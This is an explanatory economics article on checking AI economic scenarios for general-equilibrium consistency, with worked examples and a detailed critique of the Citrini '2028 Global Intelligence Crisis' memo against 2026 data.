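# Testing AI Scenarios for General-Equilibrium Consistency

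## What it means for a scenario to be consistent

A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go, not necessarily the most likely one. AI scenarios usually start with one large change, such as the automation of most office work, and describe its effects on jobs, profits and growth. Testing such a scenario for general-equilibrium consistency means checking whether the prices, wages, incomes and purchases it describes could all occur together in one economy.

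The usual definition of a scenario already requires some consistency. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has used scenarios for decades, and its *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* links the term to "a coherent and internally consistent set of assumptions". A scenario in this sense is neither a prediction nor a forecast. According to a box of definitions in the IPCC's *Working Group II* report, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely".

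Writers on AI make the same reservation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios. Citrini Research and Alap Shah presented their 2026 story of white-collar layoffs and a stock-market crash as "a scenario, not a prediction", in a preface that OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces. This reservation is a fair answer to the objection that the events are improbable, but it doesn't address the objection that they could not happen together.

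### From one firm to the whole economy

Much of the detail in AI scenarios concerns single firms. For example, an insurer might buy an AI system, dismiss half its claims clerks and earn more. This reasoning is sound for one insurer because the firm is so small relative to the economy that its layoffs barely change what its customers earn or what clerks earn elsewhere. Economists call this partial equilibrium analysis, which studies one market or firm while treating prices and incomes elsewhere as fixed.

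Problems arise when the author tells the same story about every insurer, bank and law firm at once and adds up the results. The dismissed clerks were also customers. Rival insurers cut their premiums, which leaves policyholders with money to spend on something else. The clerks look for other work and push down wages where they find it. A software company that sold one licence per clerk loses revenue, but its clients save the same sum. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, an economist's reply to the Citrini scenario, Albrecht (2026) argues that the error is to generalise from companies to the economy, since what is true of one company need not be true of all of them together.

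In general equilibrium, prices, wages, incomes and quantities are determined jointly across all markets, so they are consistent with one another. In the textbook version, every market also clears, which means buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer at the going price. In a labour market that clears, everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one.

The best-known mistake of firm-by-firm reasoning is the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) counters it with the example of American farming, whose share of the workforce fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000 without a fall in total employment. Households earn their income from businesses and spend it at businesses, so the demand for labour in one industry depends on what people in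 all the others earn and buy.

It matters whether a scenario breaks an accounting identity or a market-clearing condition. An accounting identity is an equation that is true by definition, such as total output equalling total income and total spending. Every dollar of output is a dollar of income to someone, as Albrecht points out, and no change in technology or behaviour can alter that. Market clearing is a claim about behaviour that can fail, as it does in recessions.

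### Two industries and 100 workers

The answer can change a lot once prices and purchases respond. In a simple example, an economy has 100 workers, 50 in paperwork and 50 in care. Each worker produces one unit a month and earns a wage of 1, and all revenue goes to wages. A unit of either service therefore sells for 1, and the workers spend their combined income of 100 on 50 units of each. Then AI halves the labour needed per unit of paperwork.

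If people keep buying 50 units of paperwork, 25 workers can supply them and the other 25 are idle. Anyone who estimates unemployment by multiplying the number of jobs by the share of work that AI can do is making this calculation.

But a unit of paperwork now contains half as much labour, and since all revenue goes to wages, its price falls to 0.5. Care still sells for 1. What happens next depends on an elasticity, which is the percentage response of one quantity to a one percent change in another. The relevant one is the elasticity of substitution, written ε below: how readily buyers switch between two goods when their relative price changes. If ε is the same at all prices and buyers give the two goods equal weight, then

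units of paperwork ÷ units of care = (price of care ÷ price of paperwork)^ε = 2^ε

Each unit of paperwork takes half the labour of a unit of care, so the ratio of workers is half the ratio of units:

paperwork workers ÷ care workers = 2^ε ÷ 2 = 2^(ε − 1)

At an elasticity of 1, this ratio is 1 and no workers move. At 0.5, the ratio is 0.707, so paperwork employs 100 × 0.707 ÷ 1.707, or 41.4 workers, and care employs the other 58.6. At 0, the ratio is 0.5, so paperwork employs 33.3 workers and care employs 66.7.

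| Case | Paperwork workers | Care workers | Idle | Units of paperwork | Units of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| After AI, same purchases | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| After AI, elasticity 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| After AI, elasticity 0.5 | 41.4 | 58.6 | 0 | 82.8 | 58.6 |
| After AI, elasticity 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| After AI, elasticity 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 133.3 | 33.3 |

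The row for zero elasticity is perhaps the surprising one. These buyers always want one unit of care with each unit of paperwork, yet 33.3 workers still do paperwork, not 25. The pair used to cost 2 and now costs 1.5, so an income of 100 buys 66.7 pairs instead of 50. Cheaper paperwork has made people richer, and they spend the gain on both services.

*Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth* (Ngai and Pissarides, 2004) derives the same relation for any number of consumer industries with different rates of productivity growth. Workers move from faster-improving industries to slower ones if the elasticity is below 1, and in the opposite direction if it is above 1. If it is exactly 1, prices change but workers don't move between industries.

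The case with 25 idle workers violates no accounting identity. The 75 people with jobs earn 75, which is the cost of 50 units of paperwork at 0.5 and 50 units of care at 1, so output, income and spending are equal. But the labour market does not clear, because 25 people would work at the going wage, and would spend what they earned, yet nobody hires them. An author who keeps them idle has to explain why.

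High unemployment and fast growth can occur together in a model whose accounts add up, but the example leaves out the explanations for this. It assumes that workers change industry at once, whereas a claims clerk would need time to become a nurse. Korinek and colleagues include slow job search in their model. In their extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, while nearly one in five workers in cognitive occupations is unemployed.

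No one in the example owns the machines, either. Suppose the owners of the AI charge 0.25 per unit of paperwork, so paperwork sells for 0.75. With an elasticity of 1, buyers still split their spending evenly between paperwork and care. Paperwork then employs 40 workers, care employs 60, and total income is 120, of which the owners receive 20. All 100 workers still have jobs, provided the owners spend their 20 or lend it to someone who does. If they leave it unspent, there are no buyers for part of what the workers could produce.

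### What adjusts and what stays fixed

When a shock hits an economy, something in it has to adjust. The Open University's *Macro Closure*, a lesson for model builders, illustrates this with the identity that household saving plus government saving equals investment. If the modeller fixes all three and then introduces a shock, the equations have no solution, so one of the three must be free to change. The modeller's choice of what adjusts and what stays fixed is called the closure. The term comes from computable general equilibrium (CGE) models, which are numerical models of many industries and households, but a scenario written in prose also has a closure, whether or not its author has thought about it.

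In AI scenarios, the choice usually matters most for the labour market. The Open University's *Core Concept* lesson explains that the modeller can either fix the number of workers and let the wage move until employers want them all, or fix the wage and let employment move. The two-industry example, once purchases adjust, uses the first option. It assumes that all 100 people work, so no elasticity could have produced unemployment.

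A recent paper on public finances, *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), makes the same choice. Its workforce is fixed and a common wage clears the labour market, so "displacement" in the model refers to tasks moving to capital, not to a fall in total employment. The model also takes the rental rate of capital, the price of using machinery or computing equipment for a period, from the world market, so domestic automation cannot raise it. These simplifications are reasonable for a paper about how automation shifts workers and income between industries. But the model cannot serve as evidence that AI will not cause unemployment, because it assumes full employment from the start.

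The right closure depends partly on how long a period the scenario covers. In the St. Louis Fed's account, spending determines employment in the short run, while in the long run the number of jobs roughly follows the number of people who want to work. A two-year scenario can leave wages stuck and workers idle without much explanation, but a thirty-year scenario needs a reason why wages never adjusted or why the workers never found other work.

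### Three verdicts

Critics often call a scenario "inconsistent" when they mean quite different things, and the author's proper reply depends on which.

A scenario contradicts itself when no behaviour by anyone could make all its statements true. Suppose that in the two-industry economy, paperwork firms still sell 50 units at the old price of 1 and pay 25 workers the old wage of 1, but nobody receives the remaining 25 of revenue. This is impossible because all 50 must be somebody's income. Albrecht makes the same point about a whole economy, where total output cannot rise while every component of spending falls. Accounting identities alone show the contradiction, and the only remedy is to rewrite the scenario.

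A scenario needs an unstated assumption when its events could occur together only if something the author has not mentioned is also true. The 25 idle workers are an example, and the slump in the Citrini scenario is another on one reading. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman could see AI causing a recession only if the firms and workers who lose from it carried heavy debts, and so cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs. Krugman saw no evidence that they do. This is a strong objection, but it does not show that the scenario contradicts itself. It depends on household and company debt, which people can measure.

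A scenario is consistent but unlikely when nothing is missing from it but its magnitudes are implausible. If the elasticity in the example is 5, paperwork employs 94 of the 100 workers, and care shrinks from 50 units to about 6. Every market clears and every account balances, yet hardly anyone would expect people to give up most of their care because paperwork had become cheap. Judging this requires evidence about how people and firms respond, which is often thin. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution across work tasks at 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below one to above one. Their elasticity is between tasks, not consumer services, but a similar range in the two-industry example would leave it unclear even whether workers move into paperwork or out of it.

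### Equilibrium, welfare and truth

An economy can be in equilibrium without being calm or producing a tolerable outcome. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes an economy in which each firm keeps the whole cost saving from automating a job but bears only a fraction of the sales lost when the dismissed worker stops buying, while its rivals bear the rest. Rational firms therefore automate more than is good for them collectively, and both workers and owners end up worse off. This result can hold in general equilibrium if adjustment is slow or costly. Full automation, which AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) treats as a distant possibility, is a simpler case. Goods would become very cheap and nearly all income would go to the owners of machines, but the economy's accounts would still balance.

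An equilibrium can also change over time. On the growth path that Ngai and Pissarides describe, total output grows steadily while relative prices keep changing and workers keep moving between industries. Equilibrium analysis can therefore apply to an economy that AI keeps changing, although a model that only compares the economy before and after AI, ignoring the years between, is open to the objection that it leaves out this continuing change.

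Passing the test is also no evidence that a scenario will come true. Korinek and colleagues' modest, substantial and extreme scenarios put output in 2030 at 1.6, 8.3 and 32 percent above its path without AI. All three come from the same equations, and at most one can happen. Central banks' scenarios similarly supply mechanisms and causal stories but no assessment of probability, according to *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026). Consistency may not even guarantee a coherent narrative. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), which tests how well the elements of a scenario support one another, treats that kind of consistency as necessary but not sufficient.

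A forecast can be wrong even if its parts fit together, which is easy to forget when forecasters advertise the fit. Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a commodity trading adviser, reasonably complain in the online magazine ProMarket that economists estimate AI's effects on growth, jobs and prices separately, so the figures may not add up. They instead derive all three from one model, which yields about $2 trillion of extra American output and 20 million lost jobs in the long run. But they also assume that there is a ceiling on how much of each industry AI can automate, and that the ceiling does not rise as AI improves. If that assumption is wrong, their forecasts for output, jobs and prices will all be wrong, even though they are consistent with one another.

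## Following income and spending through the Citrini scenario

CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is a fictional memo to investors, dated 30 June 2028, that looks back on two years of economic decline. Alap Shah contributed the idea and CitriniResearch wrote the text. The memo contains dozens of figures, so readers can check whether the figures are consistent with each other.

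### From cheap software to doubtful mortgages

The scenario starts in late 2025, when AI coding tools become good enough that a company can rebuild much of the software it rents in weeks. Buyers threaten to do this, and one supplier that had planned a 5 percent price rise renews at a 30 percent discount instead. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software by the seat, also loses revenue because clients who dismiss 15 percent of their staff cancel 15 percent of their licences. ServiceNow then cuts its own workforce by 15 percent and spends the savings on AI.

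By early 2027, AI agents also shop on consumers' behalf. They compare insurers at every renewal, pick the cheapest of dozens of delivery apps, and pay in digital currency to avoid card fees of 2 to 3 percent. Travel sites, estate agents, card issuers and delivery companies lose much of their income.

In the scenario, dismissed office workers take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year becomes an Uber driver on $45,000, and people like her push down pay for existing drivers. Professionals who still have jobs save more in case they are next. In CitriniResearch's figures, white-collar workers make up half of employment and account for about 75 percent of discretionary consumer spending, so retailers and restaurants lose sales quickly once savings run down. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

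The trouble then spreads to finance. Private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders to companies, have financed many buyouts of software firms. A $5 billion loan to Zendesk, a maker of customer-service software, falls to 58 cents on the dollar. Several of the big lenders own life insurers and have put policyholders' savings into such loans. When regulators demand more capital, the insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a falling market, and share prices crash in November 2027. By June 2028, house prices have dropped 11 percent in San Francisco, 9 percent in Seattle and 8 percent in Austin. Investors have started to doubt even the safest part of the $13 trillion mortgage market, although delinquencies are still well below 2008 levels.

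When the memo ends, unemployment is 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, has fallen from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent. Federal tax receipts are 12 percent below the path the Congressional Budget Office projected. CitriniResearch attributes all this to a loop with "no natural brake", in which companies replace workers with AI, those workers spend less, sales weaken, and companies replace more workers to protect their profits.

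### The market reaction

The social media post that launched the memo drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. Shares fell in software and finance companies, including many that the memo names.

In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economist Noah Smith doubts that traders learned anything new from the post. He finds it hard to believe that no analyst covering Visa or Mastercard had thought about AI before a blogger did, and he suspects a wave of panic selling. DoorDash's app, for example, was always easy to copy. Its profits come from having been first and from the size of its network, which a coding tool cannot reproduce.

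Smith also separates two claims that the memo treats as one. The first is about which industries and jobs AI will disrupt, and the second is about what this would do to the whole economy. The fall in share prices bears only on the first. If Mastercard loses its fees, merchants and their customers keep the money, but the gain is spread across so many of them that no share price visibly rises.

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, published a rebuttal by Frank Flight within days. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that Flight disputed both claims. His evidence on industries included an 11 percent rise over the year in job postings for software engineers and a survey in which daily use of AI at work was barely growing. These figures describe early 2026, so they couldn't settle what would happen by 2028.

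### "Ghost GDP"

The memo's best-known phrase is "Ghost GDP", for output that statisticians record but that "never circulates through the real economy". The accounts themselves leave no room for such a thing:

total output = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

total output = wages + profits + other income, including taxes on production

National accounts count output as spending by whoever bought it or, if it is unsold, as the producer's investment in inventories. Either way, the same amount is also counted as income. CitriniResearch imagines a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. Somebody owns that cluster, as Albrecht points out, and earns its revenue. The owner will consume part of it and save the rest, and savings finance investment.

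In the memo, the "velocity of money" also flatlines. Velocity is total output in current dollars divided by the stock of money, so anything that counts as output also counts towards velocity. If output and the money stock both grow by 6 percent, velocity stays flat even though no income or spending has disappeared.

Machines have no income, so they spend nothing on discretionary goods, as the joke goes, but their owners do have income to spend. The same was true of looms and tractors.

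Few people defend the phrase "Ghost GDP" as economics. Daly, who writes about software, accepts in *The Convergence Problem* that the accounting is wrong but keeps the phrase as a metaphor for companies that can produce more than their customers can absorb. Axios used it for almost the opposite idea, a technology that changes daily life without adding much to measured output, as broadcast television did. That can happen, but it would not cause a slump.

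The income from AI could still go to people who spend little of it, so a weaker version of the claim survives. Economists call the fraction of an extra dollar of income that a household spends its marginal propensity to consume, and it is usually lower for owners of capital than for workers. Flight accepts this but replies that a lower propensity is not zero, since owners can spend profits, reinvest them or pay them out, and governments can tax them. The remaining disagreement is about behaviour, which accounting can't resolve.

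The falling labour share in the memo has a historical precedent. Lichtenberg describes the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person rose while wages stagnated. So the gains from new machinery can go mainly to capital for decades. But British output kept growing throughout, so the episode is not evidence for the memo's slump.

### Where one firm's savings go

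CitriniResearch gives the example of a firm that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Suppose its sales are $120 million a year before and after the change, and it has no other costs.

| Who receives the money | Before ($ million) | After ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 70 | −30 |
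| AI suppliers | 5 | 20 | +15 |
| The firm's owners, before tax | 15 | 30 | +15 |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 0 |

Employees lose $30 million, and other people gain the same amount. The memo describes the loss in detail, down to the former manager's Uber earnings, but says much less about the gains.

The $15 million for AI suppliers pays for engineers, electricity, buildings and chips, and leaves some profit. The part spent on chips from Taiwan is income for people in Taiwan. American statisticians record the chips as investment and then subtract them as imports, so they add nothing to American output. The memo does describe Taiwan and South Korea as booming. This money leaves the American economy but stays in the world economy, and some of it would return as foreigners bought American exports or lent to American borrowers.

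The firm saves the other $15 million. If the owners keep it, they can spend it, invest it or pay tax on it. If competitors force the firm to cut its prices, its customers have $15 million more to spend elsewhere. The memo's account of this money is inconsistent. CitriniResearch writes in one passage that "every dollar saved on headcount flowed into AI capability", yet the example firm puts only half of its payroll savings into AI, and CitriniResearch stresses that the firm's total spending shrinks.

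Spending can still fall, at least at first. Suppose the employees would have spent 90 percent of the lost $30 million, while the people who now receive it spend 50 percent. Consumption drops from $27 million to $15 million, and the remaining $12 million is extra saving. If a company borrows it to build something, or the government borrows and spends it, total spending is unchanged. If nobody does, businesses sell $12 million less, and output and income fall. The scenario therefore depends on nobody borrowing the extra saving, and the memo gives no reason why that would happen in the years before the credit crisis.

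### Whether the headline figures fit together

Several of the memo's figures pass a rough check. A drop in the labour share from 56 to 46 percent is a fall of 18 percent in relative terms. Unemployment was 4.28 percent when Flight wrote, so a rise to 10.2 percent means about 6 percent fewer people in work, if the labour force stays the same size. With total output flat in dollars, average pay would then have to fall by about 12 percent to account for the rest. That is a severe cut for two years, but it is consistent with a story in which professionals become drivers.

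The tax figure is also possible. Federal receipts would be 12 percent below projections if output were on its projected path, wages were 18 percent below theirs, two-thirds of federal revenue came from wages, and the extra profits were untaxed. The government would surely collect some tax on those profits, which would narrow the gap, but the recession would widen it again.

The six-percentage-point rise in unemployment is harder to explain. It amounts to about 10 million people. Albrecht counts 160 million American workers, and CitriniResearch assumes half are white-collar, so 10 million would equal one-eighth of white-collar workers. The memo's example of a 2 percent decline in white-collar employment accounts for only 1.6 million. The other 8 million or so could have lost their jobs to further automation, or to an ordinary recession, in which case they would get them back in a recovery.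 CitriniResearch never says how many belong in each group, though the split matters a great deal for the claim that the slump has no natural end.

Albrecht doubts that automation could displace enough workers in time. Health care, construction and government employ a large part of the workforce, and a hospital cannot replace its nurses with software after a mid-year budget review.

In the same illustration, CitriniResearch says that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. But if white-collar workers do 75 percent of that spending, and 2 percent of them stop completely, the direct loss is 1.5 percent. To reach 3 or 4 percent, the workers who lost their jobs must have spent at least twice the white-collar average, or those still employed must cut back too. CitriniResearch mentions both possibilities but doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

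The loan losses look too small to cause a crash directly. In the memo, executives of large private credit firms report that software makes up 7 to 13 percent of their assets. If the whole $2.5 trillion market had the same exposure, and every software loan lost 42 percent of its value like Zendesk's, the losses would be roughly $75 billion to $135 billion, or at most about half a percent of annual US output. CitriniResearch concedes that such losses "should have been survivable". Most of the damage would therefore have to come from forced selling by the insurers.

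The income-spending identity covers current output, not the value of existing assets, so it includes neither these losses nor the 38 percent fall in share prices. They can reduce output only by making people spend less or lenders lend less.

### Where the identity objection stops

Like Albrecht, Flight argues correctly that measured output can't surge while total demand collapses. This is a problem for the memo's account of late 2026, in which output in current dollars is growing at a "mid-to-high single-digit" rate and consumer spending is showing early signs of weakness.

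But consumption can be weak while output grows if other spending rises enough. In the memo, consumption is 70 percent of output. If output grew by 6 percent in a year while consumption fell by 2 percent, all other spending would have to rise by about 25 percent. The cloud companies would account for little of that increase, since their spending of $150 billion to $200 billion per quarter in the scenario is close to the $650 billion a year that Flight reports for early 2026. CitriniResearch gives no figure for consumption in 2026. If consumption grew slowly instead of falling, the accounts would balance without difficulty.

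From 2027 the objection no longer applies. CitriniResearch writes that by the second quarter there had been "two consecutive quarters of negative real GDP growth". Output, spending and income all fall, as in every recession. Productivity can even keep rising. If output drops by 2 percent and employment by 6 percent, output per worker rises by about 4 percent.

It is also possible for consumption to collapse while AI investment booms, though Albrecht sees this as a further contradiction. A 5 percent fall in consumption reduces total output by 3.5 percent. All AI investment was only about 2 percent of output in early 2026, so it could grow by half and the economy would still shrink.

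Albrecht's better point is that investing in AI makes sense only if people have the income to buy what it produces. The memo already has an answer, which is that firms buy AI to replace more expensive workers, so the purchase can pay off even when sales are flat. That seems right for a year or two, but a firm can't save more than its payroll, and if its sales keep falling, it eventually needs less AI too.

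CitriniResearch then undermines its own defence in a passage about taxes in 2028, after the recession has begun. It writes that "the output is still there" but no longer passes through households on its way back to firms. If all the output is still there, somebody is buying it and somebody is receiving the income. But a recession means that some of the output is gone. CitriniResearch could drop the sentence and keep the recession without weakening the rest of the story.

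The identity rules out "Ghost GDP" but not the slump, which remains largely unexplained. Smith complains on Noahpinion that CitriniResearch uses no explicit model, so readers cannot tell which assumptions make the economy crash. Smith can think of two vaguely plausible ways an AI boom could cause a crash, but considers neither very likely.

Flight sets a stricter standard, under which a lasting collapse in demand would require faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power, all at once. These conditions may be fair for a permanent depression, but they are too demanding for the two years the memo covers. The Great Recession brought similar unemployment without any of them. Economists have since built models in which automation reduces total demand under less extreme assumptions than Flight's.

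### Which prices move

Albrecht's answer to the loop with no brake is that falling prices are the brake, because people buy more of what becomes cheaper. CitriniResearch does let many prices move:

- Software licences renew at a discount, and delivery apps pass 90 to 95 percent of their fees to drivers.
- The commission for a home buyer's agent falls from 2.5–3 percent to under 1 percent.
- Pay falls in service and gig work as former professionals arrive.
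- The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, the American government's benchmark borrowing cost, falls from 4.3 to 3.2 percent.
- Shares, software loans, houses in technology cities and the Indian rupee all lose value.

The memo presents nearly all of these only as somebody's loss. On a $500,000 house, the lower commission costs the real estate agent at least $7,500, but the buyer or seller keeps that money. Policyholders likewise gain what insurers lose when AI agents shop around. The memo never adds up these gains or accounts for households spending them. It uses the phrase "deflationary spiral" but gives no figure for consumer prices. A family whose income has fallen by 10 percent is in much less trouble if its bills have fallen by 8 percent. But its mortgage payment is fixed in dollars, so cheaper goods would not rescue a heavily indebted household.

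The fall in bond yields should also help home buyers and refinancing owners who have secure jobs. American mortgage rates tend to follow the ten-year yield. If they fell by the same 1.1 percentage points, say from 6.3 to 5.2 percent, the monthly payment on a new thirty-year loan of $500,000 would drop 11 percent, from about $3,095 to $2,745. Lenders might not pass on the lower yields during a credit crisis, but in the scenario yields fall months before the crisis. The memo leaves these borrowers out.

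The price of computing power only falls in the Citrini scenario. By March 2027 the median American uses ten times as many tokens, the units of text that AI models process, as at the end of 2026. The main chip manufacturer is running at over 95 percent of capacity and a leading maker of power turbines has sold out until 2040, yet AI keeps getting cheaper. Flight argues that rapid automation would instead drive up the price of computing until human workers were cheaper for some tasks, at which point AI would stop replacing them.

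How strong this brake would be depends on which of CitriniResearch's examples is more realistic. The firm described earlier spends an extra $15 million on AI to save $30 million in wages. If the price of AI doubled, its costs would be $110 million with either mix of workers and AI, and it would have no reason to automate. But the memo also says that an AI agent costing $200 a month can do the work of the $180,000 product manager. The manager costs 75 times as much as the agent, so no likely shortage of chips would raise the price of AI enough to save the manager's job. At that ratio, though, replacing $30 million of payroll would cost only $400,000, so AI suppliers would earn very little and almost all the saving would go to the firm's owners and customers. CitriniResearch's scenario requires AI to be cheap enough to replace everyone and expensive enough to make its suppliers immensely rich.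 Both could be true if the volume of AI work grew enormously, but then people would have to buy what all that AI produced.

### The record to December 2026

The memo contains several claims about late 2026, which can now be compared with what happened.

| Subject | In the scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 peak | Near 8,000 in October | 7,822.72 on 6 October |
| Job openings | Below 5.5 million in October | 7.739 million in October |
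| Unemployed people per opening | About 1.7 | About 0.9 |
| White-collar openings | Collapsing | Rising in October |
| Real wages | Falling for most of the year | Down about 0.7 percent over the year to November |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | Starting to fall from 4.3 percent | 5.08 percent on 2 December |
| AI infrastructure companies | Performing well | Chip shares 36 percent below their June peak in early November |

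The memo's stock market figure was close. *S&P 500 Closes at a Fresh Record* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports a record close about 2 percent below the memo's 8,000, in the month CitriniResearch had chosen for the peak. *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time* (Randall, 2026) reports that, as in the memo, AI companies drove the market up, while other shares struggled with high interest rates. But this is weak evidence for the crisis that is supposed to follow. Someone who expected AI to make nearly everyone richer would also have predicted a boom in AI shares, so the boom doesn't support the memo over that view.

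Share prices then fell, though not in the way the memo describes. By 20 November the S&P 500 was 10 percent below its record, with AI stocks leading the decline, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. stocks tumble, and the S&P 500 drops* (2026). Chip companies had already lost more than a third of their value, according to Kadoa's *The AI sell-off compared to well-known stock market crashes* (2026). In the scenario, AI suppliers prosper while the companies that sell to consumers fail. November's losses started with the AI suppliers, which makes them closer to an ordinary investment bust than to the start of the Citrini crisis.

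Job openings are the memo's clearest miss. It put them at 5.5 million, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026) gives a preliminary official figure of 7.739 million for October, the highest since May 2024. September's figure was 7.525 million, so the memo's number is too low for either month. The memo also calls 5.5 million a 15 percent fall over the year, but Fortune (2025) reported 7.67 million openings for October 2025. Unless that number was later revised down substantially, a drop to 5.5 million would have been 28 percent.

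The openings were also in white-collar industries, where the scenario predicts job losses. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, while layoffs stayed near historic lows. One month of data on two industries is not a trend, and Irwin adds that these professions had seen weak job creation in recent years. Still, the loss of white-collar jobs is the first step in CitriniResearch's scenario. If it is not visible in openings or layoffs, the steps that depend on it cannot have begun on schedule. The same events could still begin a year or two late, so the data are stronger evidence against the scenario's dates than against its mechanism.

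Unemployment of 4.0 percent in November is consistent with the memo, which has the rate staying fairly low until 2027, but it is less reassuring than it looks. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and that the rate fell only because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. Still, there was more than one opening for each of the 6.9 million unemployed people reported in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

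Real wages fell, as CitriniResearch said they would. Hourly pay rose by 3 percent over the year to November, while prices rose by about 3.7 percent. In the memo, real wages fall because displaced professionals compete for other people's jobs. But in 2026 an energy shock was pushing up prices, which is enough to lower real wages without AI displacing anyone. The fall supports the scenario only if it has the same cause, and the figures for job openings suggest that it doesn't.

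CitriniResearch expected bond yields to fall as investors foresaw weaker consumer spending. Instead they rose, reaching 5.08 percent on 2 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Investors were worried about oil prices, the war against Iran, government spending and further rate rises by the Federal Reserve, according to Global Times' *US 10-year treasury yield hits highest level since 2007 amid inflation fears* (2026). Yields would probably have risen on this news even if some investors did fear for consumer spending, so the rise is poor evidence about AI. But companies and home buyers now face higher borrowing costs than the memo assumed, which changes the starting point for 2027.

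In the memo's scenario, the next events to check are the recession, with two successive quarters of shrinking output by mid-2027, and a rise in new weekly claims for unemployment benefit to 487,000 in the third quarter.

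## When job losses can reduce total spending

In any scenario, including Citrini's, automation reduces total spending only if the people who gain income spend less of it than the workers did and nobody else borrows and spends the difference. Economists have built models in which this happens, but each depends on an assumption that a scenario's author could easily leave out.

Two adjustments normally limit the fall in spending. When people try to save more, interest rates tend to drop, which encourages companies to build and households to buy homes. When goods go unsold, prices drop, so people's money and savings buy more. Economists call the resulting increase in spending the Pigou effect.

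Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) relies on both adjustments to argue that demand would not fall short even in a world with very advanced AI. People who had permanently lost their jobs would still buy things, even if only better seeds for their vegetable gardens, and the central bank could still create money that somebody would want to invest. Demand would fall short only if the prospects for investment and consumption were miserable. The argument seems right for people with savings, but not for heavily indebted households, whose payments stay fixed in dollars.

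Wages also have to adjust. In a Bank of Canada paper, *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) find that AI lowers the demand for labour in the short run whether it replaces workers or makes them more productive. Unemployment can follow if employers cannot cut nominal wages. Lower wages would make workers cheaper to hire but leave them with less to spend, so it isn't obvious that flexible wages solve the problem.

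### An island with too many fish

The economist Alex Imas starts *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with a parable suggested by Tom Cunningham. On an island, 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts with nets and ladders that belong to 10 owners. The workers spend everything they earn. The owners are rich, and each eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, which is all they want.

Someone then invents nets that catch fish by themselves. The fishermen move to the coconut groves, fish become cheap, and the workers may well be better off than before. But then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts, and the workers have no income to buy food. The owners still want only 200 units of food a day, so machines that could produce 10,000 units stand mostly idle.

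The parable leaves out what the workers would do next. The old nets and ladders are now worthless to the owners, so the workers should be able to rent them for almost nothing and feed each other. They would be no richer than before, but they would not starve. The workers would stay idle only if the owners also controlled something else they cannot do without, such as the fishing grounds or the groves.

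### From 100 to 52

Imas turns the parable into a model in which demand determines output. Firms produce only what people want to buy, however much they could produce. Households buy a baseline amount regardless of their income, and on top of that they spend part of what they earn. The model uses the average of workers' and owners' marginal propensities to consume, weighted by their shares of income:

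average propensity = labour share × workers' propensity + (1 − labour share) × owners' propensity

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average propensity)

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Workers' propensity to consume | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Owners' propensity to consume | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average propensity | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
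| Output | 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100 | 40 ÷ 0.765 = 52.3 |

Suppose firms kept producing 100 units after automation. Workers would earn 5 and spend 4.5 of it, while owners would earn 95 and spend 19. With the baseline of 40, total purchases would come to 63.5, leaving 36.5 units unsold. Firms would then cut production, which would reduce incomes and therefore purchases, until output fell to 52.3.

Prices in this example fall by 30 percent, but baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40, because Imas assumes that people approach satiation, a limit beyond which they want no more of anything, however cheap it is. To keep output at 100, baseline consumption would have to double to 76.5.

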